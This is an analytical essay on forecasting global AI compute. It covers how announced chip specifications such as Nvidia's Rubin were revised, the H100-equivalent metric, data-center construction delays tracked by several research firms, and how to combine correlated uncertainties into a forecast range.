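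Rubin's first figures date from March 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* gave 1.2 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 packages, or 16.7 petaflops each. It also gave a 4-bit rate equal to 50 petaflops per package and described it as dense, which was probably wrong. Nvidia now labels the 50 as sparse and gives 35 as the dense rate. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis had put the dense 4-bit rate at 33.3 petaflops, exactly twice the 8-bit rate from March. A forecaster who tracked the dense 4-bit figure would have recorded a 30% downgrade that probably never took place.

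TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* gives the January 2026 bandwidth for AMD's MI455X, the accelerator in the Helios rack, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives the later figure. It is still uncertain whether AMD will deliver the chip in 2026, so the bandwidth could change again.

Custom chips are harder to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.66 H100e. But this is the specification of a chip already in service, and without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether it changed.

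Power is hard to estimate for a similar reason. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia had not disclosed Rubin's power consumption at the January launch. A month later, Chu and colleagues put the maximum at 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. Nvidia also offers a default setting of 1,800 watts. The 2,300-watt setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less, so an operator short of electricity could use the lower setting and install about 20% more racks.

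### Rubin's memory bandwidth

Rubin's stated bandwidth rose from 13 TB/s in March 2025 to 20.5 TB/s that September and 22 TB/s in January 2026, then fell to 19.2 TB/s in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

The chip has eight stacks of HBM4, each with 2,048 data connections, or pins. Every extra gigabit per second on each pin therefore adds about 2 TB/s:

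- 6.4 gigabits per second, the speed behind the first announcement according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*, gives 13 TB/s.
- 8 gigabits, the top speed in the industry standard, gives 16 TB/s.
- 10.75 gigabits gives the 22 TB/s of January 2026.
- 9.375 gigabits gives the current 19.2 TB/s.

Nvidia could announce higher bandwidth without redesigning the GPU because the extra speed was to come from the memory makers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) reported that Nvidia had asked for 10 gigabits per second per pin and that it was uncertain whether suppliers could deliver. By January the request exceeded 11, and all three HBM makers had to revise their designs. In February, Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s than 22. Their forecast was nearly right, and it came about seven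 months before Nvidia changed its own figure.

Nvidia made the change without an announcement, by editing its product pages in the first eleven days of September. The press noticed only in late October, when IT Home's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* compared the pages with a copy from June. To keep a usable record, forecasters need to save dated copies of specifications, because the original figures may disappear.

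The same edit cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The edit affected the eight-GPU version of Rubin more than the rack. TechRadar reports that the eight-GPU version lost 26% of its memory bandwidth and that its total 8-bit rate fell from 140 to 130 petaflops. The new rate is about 16.3 petaflops per GPU, 7% below the January figure and 2% or 3% below the one from March 2025.

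IT Home points out that a lower speed requirement lets more of the memory makers' output qualify for Rubin, which could increase how many GPUs Nvidia can build. H100e depends only on arithmetic performance, so the bandwidth cut may have raised total H100e while making each chip less useful. A simulation that draws specifications and volumes independently leaves out the link between them.

### Revisions in both directions

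Specifications have moved both up and down after announcement, whereas launches are recorded only as on time or late, because an early chip counts as on time. The 8-bit rate, the only one used to calculate H100e, stayed the same for the B200 and ended between 3% below and 5% above the first announcement for Rubin. Based on these figures, there is no reason to discount announced dense 8-bit rates across the board, as long as the design stays the same. However, the figures cover only two chips from one company and do not show that Intel or a newcomer would do as well.

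The measured change also depends on the starting date. Rubin's specified bandwidth is much higher than it was in March 2025 but 13% lower than in January 2026, and none of its main compute or memory figures has improved since January 2026. A forecaster who adopts a specification that competition has just pushed up should expect it to come down a little.

A design change can cause a much larger error. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra with four dies and 1 TB of memory per package. The planned rack had 144 packages and 5 exaflops of 8-bit compute, or about 35 petaflops (17.5 H100e) per package. The reported switch to two dies would roughly halve that. *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that Nvidia has also tested versions with 192 and 256 GB of memory, less than the regular Rubin has. Nvidia has confirmed neither change.

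How much halving a package's performance reduces the world's supply of compute depends on what limits production. If logic dies are the limit, the same dies fill twice as many packages and total H100e stays the same. If the number of packages is fixed, total H100e falls by half. A volume forecast made for the four-die design therefore can't be assumed to hold for the two-die design.

### AI 2027's projection for Rubin

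In April 2025 Dean projected that Rubin would perform 6 petaflops (6,000 trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. The shipped chip performs 4 petaflops, a third less. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so Dean's figure implies 12 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin delivers 17.5 petaflops, 46% more than that.

Dean expected Rubin to be about 2.4 times as fast as the B200. Dean assumed a die area 1.2 times as large, a 1.7-fold gain from TSMC's newer process and a 1.1-fold gain from other improvements. These factors multiply to 2.2, so the projection was slightly high even on its own assumptions. Nvidia instead kept two dies, each about the largest that can be printed in one exposure. According to Chu and colleagues, it raised the number of computing blocks from 160 to 224 and the clock speed by 25%. It also doubled the width of the matrix units,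 but only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit rate rose by a factor of 3.5 and the 16-bit rate by a factor of 1.6.

Rubin is equivalent to 4 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.8 in 8-bit, whereas Dean expected 6. Dean's adjustment for bit length does not remove the difference between formats, because it gives an H100 about 15,800 in either one but gives Rubin 64,000 in 16-bit and 140,000 in 8-bit. A forecast in H100e that extends past Blackwell therefore has to specify the number format.

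Nvidia's own roadmap would have been a better guide. Nvidia had announced its 8-bit performance figure a few weeks before Dean published, and the rack version's final performance was within 5% of that figure.

### What belongs in H100e and what in useful work

For a chip whose design stays the same, two uncertain factors affect the H100e of an average unit:

H100e per unit = announced 8-bit rate / 1,979 trillion × R × V

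R is the revision of the specification between the announcement and the product. V corrects for the mix of variants customers buy, because makers tend to advertise the fastest one. At Blackwell's launch, Tom's Hardware listed dense 8-bit rates that correspond to 1.8 H100e for the B100, 2.3 for the B200 and 2.5 for each GPU in the GB200. If a quarter of all sales were B200s and the rest GB200s, a forecast that used the GB200 rate for every GPU would be less than 3% too high.

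The mix of generations has a much larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 held about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell, which makes the average chip worth 1.6 H100e. Counting every chip as a Blackwell would overstate the total by more than half. But each generation has its own term in the compute identity, so the ramp model already accounts for this mix. V should therefore cover only variants within a generation.

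H100e is defined by peak rates, so it leaves out the gap between peak and sustained speed. To forecast useful work, such as the size of a training run, the forecaster also multiplies by utilization, the share of the peak rate that a chip sustains on a real job. Dean assumes 40% for training. The published specifications cannot be used to test that assumption because, as TechRadar notes, neither Nvidia's nor AMD's figures are benchmark results. Nvidia's claim that Rubin can train certain large models with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 is also the company's own projection, which it marks as subject to change. A fair independent test would run the same model on both chips, with the same number format and a known power setting.

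A chip's H100e figure can differ greatly from the useful work it does. Generating text, for example, often depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and an H100 has 3.35 TB/s. Measured by bandwidth, Rubin was worth about 3.9 H100s on its first specification, 6.6 on the one from January 2026 and 5.7 on the current one. Its H100e figure went from 8.4 to 8.8 over the same period.

### A multiplier with a range

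Epoch AI expresses uncertainty of this kind as lognormal multipliers. For the efficiency of the Nvidia and Google chips in Anthropic's fleet, for example, it uses a median of 1.0 and a 90% interval from 0.8 to 1.25. For any lognormal interval from a to b:

median = √(a × b)

standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(b/a) / 3.29

To combine independent multipliers, a forecaster multiplies the medians and adds the squares of the standard deviations. The table applies this method to a chip announced one or two years ahead. The inputs are judgements. The range for R is wider than the changes seen in the B200 and Rubin because two chips are too few to show how large such changes can get.

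| Multiplier on announced 8-bit rate | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the same design (R) | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.18 |
| Variants sold (V) | 0.96 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.81 to 1.14 |
| Both, with a 10% chance that a redesign halves the rate | 0.95 | 0.48 to 1.13 |

Applying the third row to Rubin's March 2025 figure gives a median of 8.1 H100e and an interval from 6.8 to 9.6. The shipped versions, at 8.2 and 8.8 H100e, fall inside that interval, but this does not test the method because the inputs were chosen with knowledge of Rubin's outcome.

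The range is wider for useful work. If utilization has a median of 40% and a 90% interval from 30% to 53%, the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end rises from 1.4 to 1.9. Most of the uncertainty then comes from utilization, and the roadmap contains no information about it.

The last row of the table adds a 10% chance of a redesign. This barely changes the median and lowers the mean by only 5%, but it lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.81 to 0.48. The bottom is also sensitive to that probability, and would be 0.76 if the chance of a redesign were 4%. A simulation should therefore model the redesign and no-redesign cases separately instead of fitting one smooth curve to the published interval.

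The forecast must also count a redesign only once. If the timing model treats a redesigned chip as cancelled and lists its replacement separately, the forecaster should use the third row.

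## How long does a shipped chip take to become running compute?

A Rubin GPU adds 8.8 H100e to the world's running compute only once someone has installed it and switched it on. Nvidia records the sale earlier, after it delivers the hardware, and the buyer may be a server manufacturer rather than the company that will use the chip. The manufacturer builds the chips into servers and racks and sends them to a data center. Technicians connect each rack to power, cooling and the network, then run test jobs to find faulty parts before users can run jobs on it. A rack may also sit in storage until the building is ready.

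Epoch AI estimates that a shipped chip takes a median of about one quarter to become running compute, with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 2 quarters. Detailed evidence is scarce. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that installation took about three months from delivery to first revenue, and it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Nvidia gives a similar figure of one month for its largest customers' Rubin racks. Neither company's figure includes the time chips spend at a server manufacturer, so a median of one quarter from the sale is still reasonable.

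Technical problems can make the lag much longer. Many of the overheating GB200 racks reportedly sat unused at cloud companies for months in early 2025. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300, which uses the same kind of rack. A forecaster could therefore assume a longer lag for the first quarters of a new rack design such as Kyber than for an update to an existing design.

Even a short lag leaves a large share of chips idle when sales grow quickly. If sales grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, a one-quarter lag leaves 74% of sold compute running and a two-quarter lag leaves 55%, as with a delay to all supply. Epoch AI also estimates 74% for the chips Meta owned at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 62% to 91%, but its estimate relies on the same assumption about the lag.

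Using one typical lag for every chip underestimates the running stock. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. At 3.3-fold annual growth, 54% of the sold compute would be running, compared with 30% if every chip had the median lag of one year. A simulation should therefore vary the lag from chip to chip, as well as treat the average lag as uncertain.

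### How long a building takes

The site with the best public timeline is Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the progress of its eight buildings from satellite images, permits and company statements:

- Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 began around the end of May 2024.
- Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully running by late September, 16 months after land clearing.
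- Building 2 followed in late December.
- Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026 but probably did not run until late May.
- Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.
- Buildings 7 and 8 probably started around 1 November, a date Epoch AI extrapolated from the pace of Building 3.

Installing about 50,000 GPUs in Building 1 took at most three months. The racks arrived over those months, so the average chip was on site for less than three months before the building was fully running.

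For sites with less evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to allow for the interior work, racks and network. It assumes longer if images show no cooling or power equipment when the roof is finished. This stage can take longer than building the shell. The cloud company Nebius and its developer, DataOne, put up a building in New Jersey very quickly, but only about 25 of the promised 100 megawatts were running at the end of 2025, partly because the cooling equipment took a long time.

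Even the current state of a site can be hard to establish. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four Abilene buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI changed its date for the other two to May. Epoch AI's figure was later too low. Oracle announced the sixth building on 10 September, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that Epoch AI did not raise the recorded compute from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e until 28 October.

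### Three claims about delays in 2026

Three research firms published estimates in 2026 that seem to disagree about how many data centers would be late.

Sightline Climate, which tracks energy projects, counted 140 data centers worldwide, representing 16 gigawatts (GW) of demand, that developers planned to finish in 2026. The firm expected 30% to 50% of the projects to slip to 2027 or later, as Hiar (2026) reported in *Data center construction delays grow*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that 5 GW was under construction in February, while up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that 11 GW had little chance of running by December. The record for 2025 was better, with 26% of 110 planned projects late and 10% quietly changing their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*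 (2026).

In April the *Financial Times* used data from the analytics group SynMax to report that about 40% of US data centers due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months. SynMax compares satellite images of building sites with permits, public statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware covered the report in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which also included denials from OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy.

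In June, SemiAnalysis responded to headlines based on Sightline's work with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). SemiAnalysis wrote that its forecast of the capacity hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for colocation (buildings that a developer rents out) had changed by less than 5%.

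| | Sightline | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | World | United States | North America |
| Unit | Projects | Sites | Capacity |
| Compared with | Developers' dates | Scheduled dates | Its own forecast six months earlier |
| Result | 30–50% late | About 40% at risk of slipping over three months | About 1% change for hyperscalers' own buildings |

The SemiAnalysis figure measures how much one firm changed its forecast, not how many buildings kept their announced dates, so it can't refute the other two. Most of the difference comes from early-stage projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues place these in 2028 or later from the start, so a delay or cancellation in 2026 doesn't affect their 2026 forecast. One of their examples is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus where they found no sign of physical work, although its developer promised 300 MW for 2026.

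Part of the dispute also depends on whether a date refers to one building or the whole campus. Tom's Hardware says the entire 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is due in the second half of 2026, but April images showed work on only one of six cleared plots. Epoch AI reports that the developer promised only the first of ten buildings for late 2026, and projects that the campus will be finished at the end of 2028. Oracle could therefore be right that the site was on schedule even if the other nine buildings were not ready in 2026.

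Knuhtsen and colleagues also dispute Sightline's count of 5 GW under construction. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. It isn't clear which region the 5 GW covers, because they compare it with 12 GW, their figure for Sightline's US total, while Axios gives it as a figure for the world. Either way, their objection suggests that Sightline's list left out a good deal of construction.

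SynMax and SemiAnalysis do disagree about the total. In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* forecast 24% to 33% less US capacity than the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis and the industry research group IIR Energy expected. SynMax agreed that projects already under construction were on schedule, and said the delays came before land clearing. But about 2 GW of the 21 GW had not reached land clearing, and several more gigawatts would have had to finish faster than comparable projects usually do. SynMax and SemiAnalysis both sell construction data, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

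### How 2026 has turned out

The year isn't over, but there is enough evidence for a partial check. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* goes back to a list of 168 projects from September 2025, totalling 11 GW, that IIR Energy expected to be online by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW arrived on time. Yet about 10 GW came online in total, because projects added to the database after September contributed another 5.3 GW. (The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, and SynMax doesn't explain the difference.)

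A forecaster who believed every date on the list would have overestimated the total by about 10%. One who correctly expected half of the listed capacity to be late, but added nothing for projects missing from the list, would have underestimated it by about 45%. Few of the added projects could have gone from bare land to completion in under ten months, so most were probably already under construction in September but not listed. SynMax counted completed buildings, some of which may not have been running yet.

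Satellite images were useful for identifying impossible dates. For 12 of the projects, the listed date was earlier than the fastest completion SynMax thought feasible. Eleven of them were late, and the average shift was 282 days. Listed dates can also be too late. SynMax found Helios 1, a converted Bitcoin mine, running on 31 July, four months before its listed start. It was early because it already had buildings and a power connection.

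The largest AI sites have mostly been late. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five of them would pass 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead as well as computing equipment. The table compares those dates with the state of the sites on 30 November 2026. Epoch AI lists their current IT power, which covers computing equipment alone, so the table converts it to facility power using Epoch AI's usual factors of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building instead.

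| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Facility power on 30 November | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1.24 GW | Reached, month unclear |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1.74 GW | Reached, probably after March |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 0.76 GW | At least 8 months late |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81 GW | At least 6 months late |
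| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 1.18 GW | About 3 months late |

The mark for Colossus 2 is inferred from SpaceX's report of about 1 GW for Colossus 1 and 2 together at the end of March, which suggests that Colossus 2 alone was probably still below the threshold. The Fairwater forecast was weak from the start, because Epoch AI had called the site "borderline 1 GW". Using the factor of 1.4 for Meta and Microsoft would not change their results.

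All five sites were already well under construction when Epoch AI made these forecasts, and at least three, probably four, missed the forecast month. SynMax's use of "on schedule" evidently allows for delays of several months at individual sites. In Epoch AI's sample, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, counting projected dates.

The early signs for 2027 are worse. In April, PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reported SynMax's finding that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction. Those projects are not necessarily late, because one due in December 2027 still had 20 months left. But SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* notes that half of the projects planned for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, and that many of those planned for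 the last quarter of 2027 were behind that pace.

### A haircut for each stage

The discount for announced capacity is better set by how far each project has progressed than by a single percentage, which treats a project that has only been announced the same as a finished building. In the invented example below, developers promise 10 GW of IT power for a date one year away. The chances are judgements, and the last two columns already include the risk that a project is never finished.

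| Stage today | Promised | Chance it is ever finished | Median delay if finished | Chance it runs on the date | Chance it runs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 GW | 30% | 24 months | 1% | 6% |
| Permitted, not started | 2 GW | 70% | 12 months | 7% | 35% |
| Under construction | 3 GW | 98% | 2 months | 45% | 93% |
| Energised, installing chips | 1 GW | 99% | None | 90% | 99% |

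Multiplying each amount by its chance gives the expected capacity:

- on the date: 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.07 + 3 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.90 = 2.4 GW
- a year later: 4 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.93 + 1 × 0.99 = 4.7 GW

A flat discount of 40%, taken from one of the headlines, would leave 6 GW on the date, about two and a half times the first sum. The evidence supports low chances for the two early stages, because Sightline's range for construction alone starts at 12 months, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the whole process from land purchase to delivery at more than four years in some cases. The 45% for projects under construction is close to SynMax's result for its 2025 list, although that list probably mixed several stages.

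If developers cancelled all 4 GW of announced projects, 40% of the planned capacity would disappear, but the forecast for the date would fall by only 0.04 GW, or less than 2%. Sightline's warning and SemiAnalysis's stable forecast can therefore both be right. The cancellations would reduce a forecast for several years later by more, since 30% of the announced projects, or 1.2 GW, would eventually have been built.

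The stages need strict definitions. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. Visible construction doesn't guarantee all three. In June 2026 Epoch AI saw structural work on the main buildings of Oracle's New Mexico campus and still projected completion in 2028. But by then the site's gas pipeline had lost its fast-track approval, and New Mexico's land office had refused it a route across state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power only in 2029, although Oracle had told investors it would deliver to its customer in the first half of 2027. A forecaster should place such a site in the "permitted" row at best, even if satellite images show construction.

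The total also has to include an allowance for projects that aren't on the list. For SynMax's 2025 list, the on-time capacity would have had to be multiplied by 1.8 to match the 10 GW that came online. The same factor would raise the 2.4 GW in this example to about 4.4 GW. Databases have improved since then, so the right factor for a current list is probably smaller, but it can still change the estimate as much as the discount does.

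### When late buildings cost compute

A late building reduces the world's running compute only if its chips can't run somewhere else. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the main data-center markets had 10.9 GW of colocation capacity in the first half of 2026, with 1.4% of it vacant. That leaves about 150 MW free, enough for one and a half Abilene buildings. But companies have found other places to run chips. Meta houses part of its Prometheus cluster in weatherproof tents, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, and the Helios site shows that an old Bitcoin mine can start quickly.

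Some deals that appear to solve a delay only change who uses the compute. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 from October 2026, which SynMax sees as a hedge against delays in Google's own construction. The deal transfers the use of those GPUs from SpaceXAI to Google. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A forecast for OpenAI should remove that capacity, but a forecast for the world should keep it, with a later date if the change of tenant delayed construction.

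Epoch AI argues that buyers won't keep purchasing chips they can't install, so a lasting shortage of buildings eventually reduces sales. Continued strong sales growth therefore suggests that the industry had no severe bottleneck in installing chips in the recent past. Sales reflect a shortage only after a delay, however, because companies may stockpile chips for a while to secure their place in the queue.

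This feedback can lead a forecaster to count the same delay twice. If a sales forecast already accounts for customers ordering fewer chips because they lack buildings, the forecaster shouldn't subtract those chips again. The long end of the deployment lag range also includes some waiting for unready sites, so someone who models buildings separately should use a shorter lag that covers only assembly, installation and testing.

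Delays to a chip and its building also overlap, so adding them overstates the delay to the cluster. If the chips arrive two months late and the building is three months late, the cluster starts three months late, because it needs both. Suppose the chips have a 30% chance of a six-month delay and the building has a 40% chance of one. Adding the average delays gives 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 months. If the two risks are independent, there is a 58% chance of at least one delay, and the average delay to the cluster is 3.5 months. If the building is late every time the chips are, the average is 2.4 months.

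Chip delays and building delays can share a cause. Core Scientific, a data-center company, had to redesign parts of its infrastructure for CoreWeave after changes to the GB200, and gave this as one reason for its own delays. In cases like this, a forecaster who adds the chip delay and the building delay as separate events will overestimate the total delay.

A chip delay can reduce compute even if the building opens on time and the operator fills it with older chips. One Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power and holds about 127,000 H100e of Blackwell chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1,453 watts for each installed Hopper GPU, the same power would support only about 71,000 H100e, which is 44% less compute than planned.

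## How do the uncertainties combine, and how much precision is left?

To get a range for the compute running on a given date, a forecaster has to combine the ranges for the number of chips shipped, the timing of their ramp, their performance and the lag before they run. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, usually makes the combined range too wide, because it assumes that everything goes badly or well at once. Treating the inputs as unrelated usually makes it too narrow, because a shortage of memory or money affects several of them.

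### Multiplying ranges

Running compute is roughly a product of factors, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If an input is lognormal and its 90% interval has a high-to-low ratio of r, the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale is w = ln r. As with the multipliers for chip performance, the variances of independent inputs add, so their widths add in squares:

w² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

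Fully correlated inputs all reach their high ends together, and their widths add directly:

w = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

In both cases the ratio for the product is e^w. With full correlation, this is the same as multiplying the separate ratios. The table applies the rule to a forecast two years ahead.

| Input | High-to-low ratio | Log-width | Log-width squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
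| H100e per unit | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Timing of ramps | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Deployment lag | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sum | | 1.76 | 0.88 |

These ratios are judgements, but most have some basis. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, a half-year difference between an early and a late ramp gives a ratio of about 1.6, and a lag that could be from 0.5 to 2 quarters gives 1.4. The ratio for performance is a little below the 1.4 for a single announced chip because part of the stock that will be in use in two years is already in service.

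If the inputs are independent, the combined log-width is √0.88 = 0.94, so the top of the 90% interval is about 2.6 times the bottom. If they are fully correlated, the log-width is 1.76 and the ratio is 5.8. For a median of 100 million H100e, the interval runs from about 62 to 160 million in the independent case and from 41 to 241 million in the fully correlated case.

Real inputs fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of logarithms has the same correlation ρ, the formula is:

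w² = (sum of squared widths) + 2ρ × (sum of the products of all pairs of widths)

| Correlation between every pair | Combined ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.8 |

When inputs are independent, the squares of their widths add, so the widest input has a disproportionate effect on the total. Knowing every chip's performance exactly would reduce the ratio for independent inputs only from 2.6 to 2.5, while knowing the number of units exactly would reduce it to 1.9. A modest correlation between the inputs affects the ratio more than all the uncertainty about performance does.

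### Why the inputs move together

TSMC makes most of the accelerators in the record of delays, so trouble with one of its processes could make several companies' chips late and scarce in the same year. A memory shortage would also affect more than one company. In its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI concentrated on Nvidia but expected Google's TPUs and other chips to face similar limits, because they all depend on a few suppliers such as TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung.

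Capital affects almost every input. If investors lose confidence in AI, cloud companies order fewer chips and postpone construction, and suppliers delay new production lines.

Export rules can change sales of several products at once. TrendForce, for example, treated H200 shipments to China as dependent on US-China relations. Export rules may matter less for the world total while chips are scarce, because buyers elsewhere can take the chips that Chinese customers can't buy.

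A disaster in Taiwan fits better as a separate branch of the scenario tree than as a correlation, because a correlation describes ordinary good and bad years. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, so a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake there could stop much of the world's accelerator production. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts the number of large AI models, leaves such events out.

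If a forecaster gives such a disaster a 1% chance each year, the chance over four years is 3.9%. Assuming the disaster is worse than nearly all ordinary outcomes, the lower end of a 90% interval then moves from the 5th percentile of ordinary outcomes to about the 1st. At 2% a year, the four-year chance is 7.8%, and the lower end falls among the disaster outcomes.

Forecasters usually have to guess the size of a correlation. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-center power and growth in GPU production, because it expected large investments in one to bring large investments in the other. It then used a Gaussian copula, which correlates the random draws without changing the distribution of each input. The study gives a sentence of reasoning for each correlation but no measurement.

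Some correlations are negative and make the range narrower. For instance, Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory speed, which weakened the chip but may allow more units. With a correlation of −0.5 between units and performance per unit, and none between the other inputs, the combined ratio in the example falls from 2.6 to 2.3.

Errors also partly cancel when a forecaster adds amounts instead of multiplying factors. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips (0.95 to 1.58 million) and 3.73 million H100e of its own TPUs (3.07 to 4.55 million). The high end of the range is about 1.7 times the low end for the Nvidia chips and 1.5 times for the TPUs, but only 1.4 times for the total of 4.98 million.

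That narrower range assumes the errors are independent, which Epoch AI calls a simplification. A mistake about Google's overall spending would push both estimates in the same direction, and if the errors were fully correlated, the ratio would be 1.5. If Google buys fewer Nvidia chips when it makes more TPUs, the errors would offset each other and the total would be more certain than Epoch AI's range implies.

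### The tightest of several limits

Multiplying the inputs is wrong when they are separate limits on the same total. If logic chip supply, memory supply and available power would each allow a median of 100 million H100e, the actual total is whichever of the three limits turns out smallest.

If the limits are independent, the chance that all three exceed their medians is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. A forecaster who reports the smallest of the three medians, 100 million, will therefore be too high seven times in eight.

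If each limit has a 90% interval of 62 to 161 million, the smallest limit has a median of about 79 million and a 90% interval of 54 to 110 million. This interval is narrower than the one for any single limit, but most of it lies below 100 million.

Correlation makes the error smaller. If every pair of limits has a correlation of 0.5, the total exceeds 100 million a quarter of the time, and with full correlation it does so half the time. The error is also small when one limit is much tighter than the others. With medians of 100, 150 and 200 million, the chance of exceeding 100 million is 46% even if the limits are independent.

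A simulation avoids the problem by drawing a value for every limit in each run and keeping the smallest. Epoch AI did this for parts of its 2024 study, which estimated the largest training run possible by 2030 given limits on power, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay in passing data between chips). Chip production alone would have allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, but the combined estimate was 2 × 10²⁹, with power most likely to be the first limit reached.

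A calculator from a Stanford course uses single values instead. By default it assumes yearly growth of 45% in chip production, 28% in memory bandwidth, 35% in networking and 15% in energy capacity, and it sets the growth of compute supply to the smallest of these, 15%. This ignores uncertainty and compares different quantities. More efficient chips get more compute from the same power, and Epoch AI's 2024 study found that chips' peak performance per watt had improved by a factor of about 1.28 a year. Power growth of 15% would then allow compute to grow by about 47% a year (1.15 × 1.28 = 1.47), so energy would not be the tightest limit.

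Limits also help check inputs that look reasonable separately. Epoch AI found that its first scenarios for 2030 would need too much power in total, so it reduced the cost of the largest training cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in its median scenario and from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in its aggressive one.

### OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025

Even a company's own disclosure about the past can leave a wide range. OpenAI has said that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI converted this into H100e with a Monte Carlo simulation, assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. The model has these steps:

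1. Start with 1,900 MW and add a rounding error of up to 50 MW in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones.
2. Allow for two meanings of the figure. With a probability of 90% it refers to IT power, and the model multiplies it by a factor close to 1. With a probability of 10% it includes cooling and other overhead, and the model divides it by a factor with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 1.7.
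3. Multiply by 0.90 to 1.20 in case OpenAI's own total is wrong. The result is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
4. Divide the power among chip types according to Nvidia's past sales, shifted by a deployment lag of 0.5 to 2 quarters. A longer lag means fewer Blackwells and more Hoppers.
5. Convert each type's power into a number of chips. The model uses 1,275 watts of server power for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200, times 1.00 to 1.35 for networking and other equipment.
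6. Convert the chips into H100e and add them up.

The median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The top of the interval is 1.75 times the bottom, even though the estimate is for a past date and the company itself supplied the main input.

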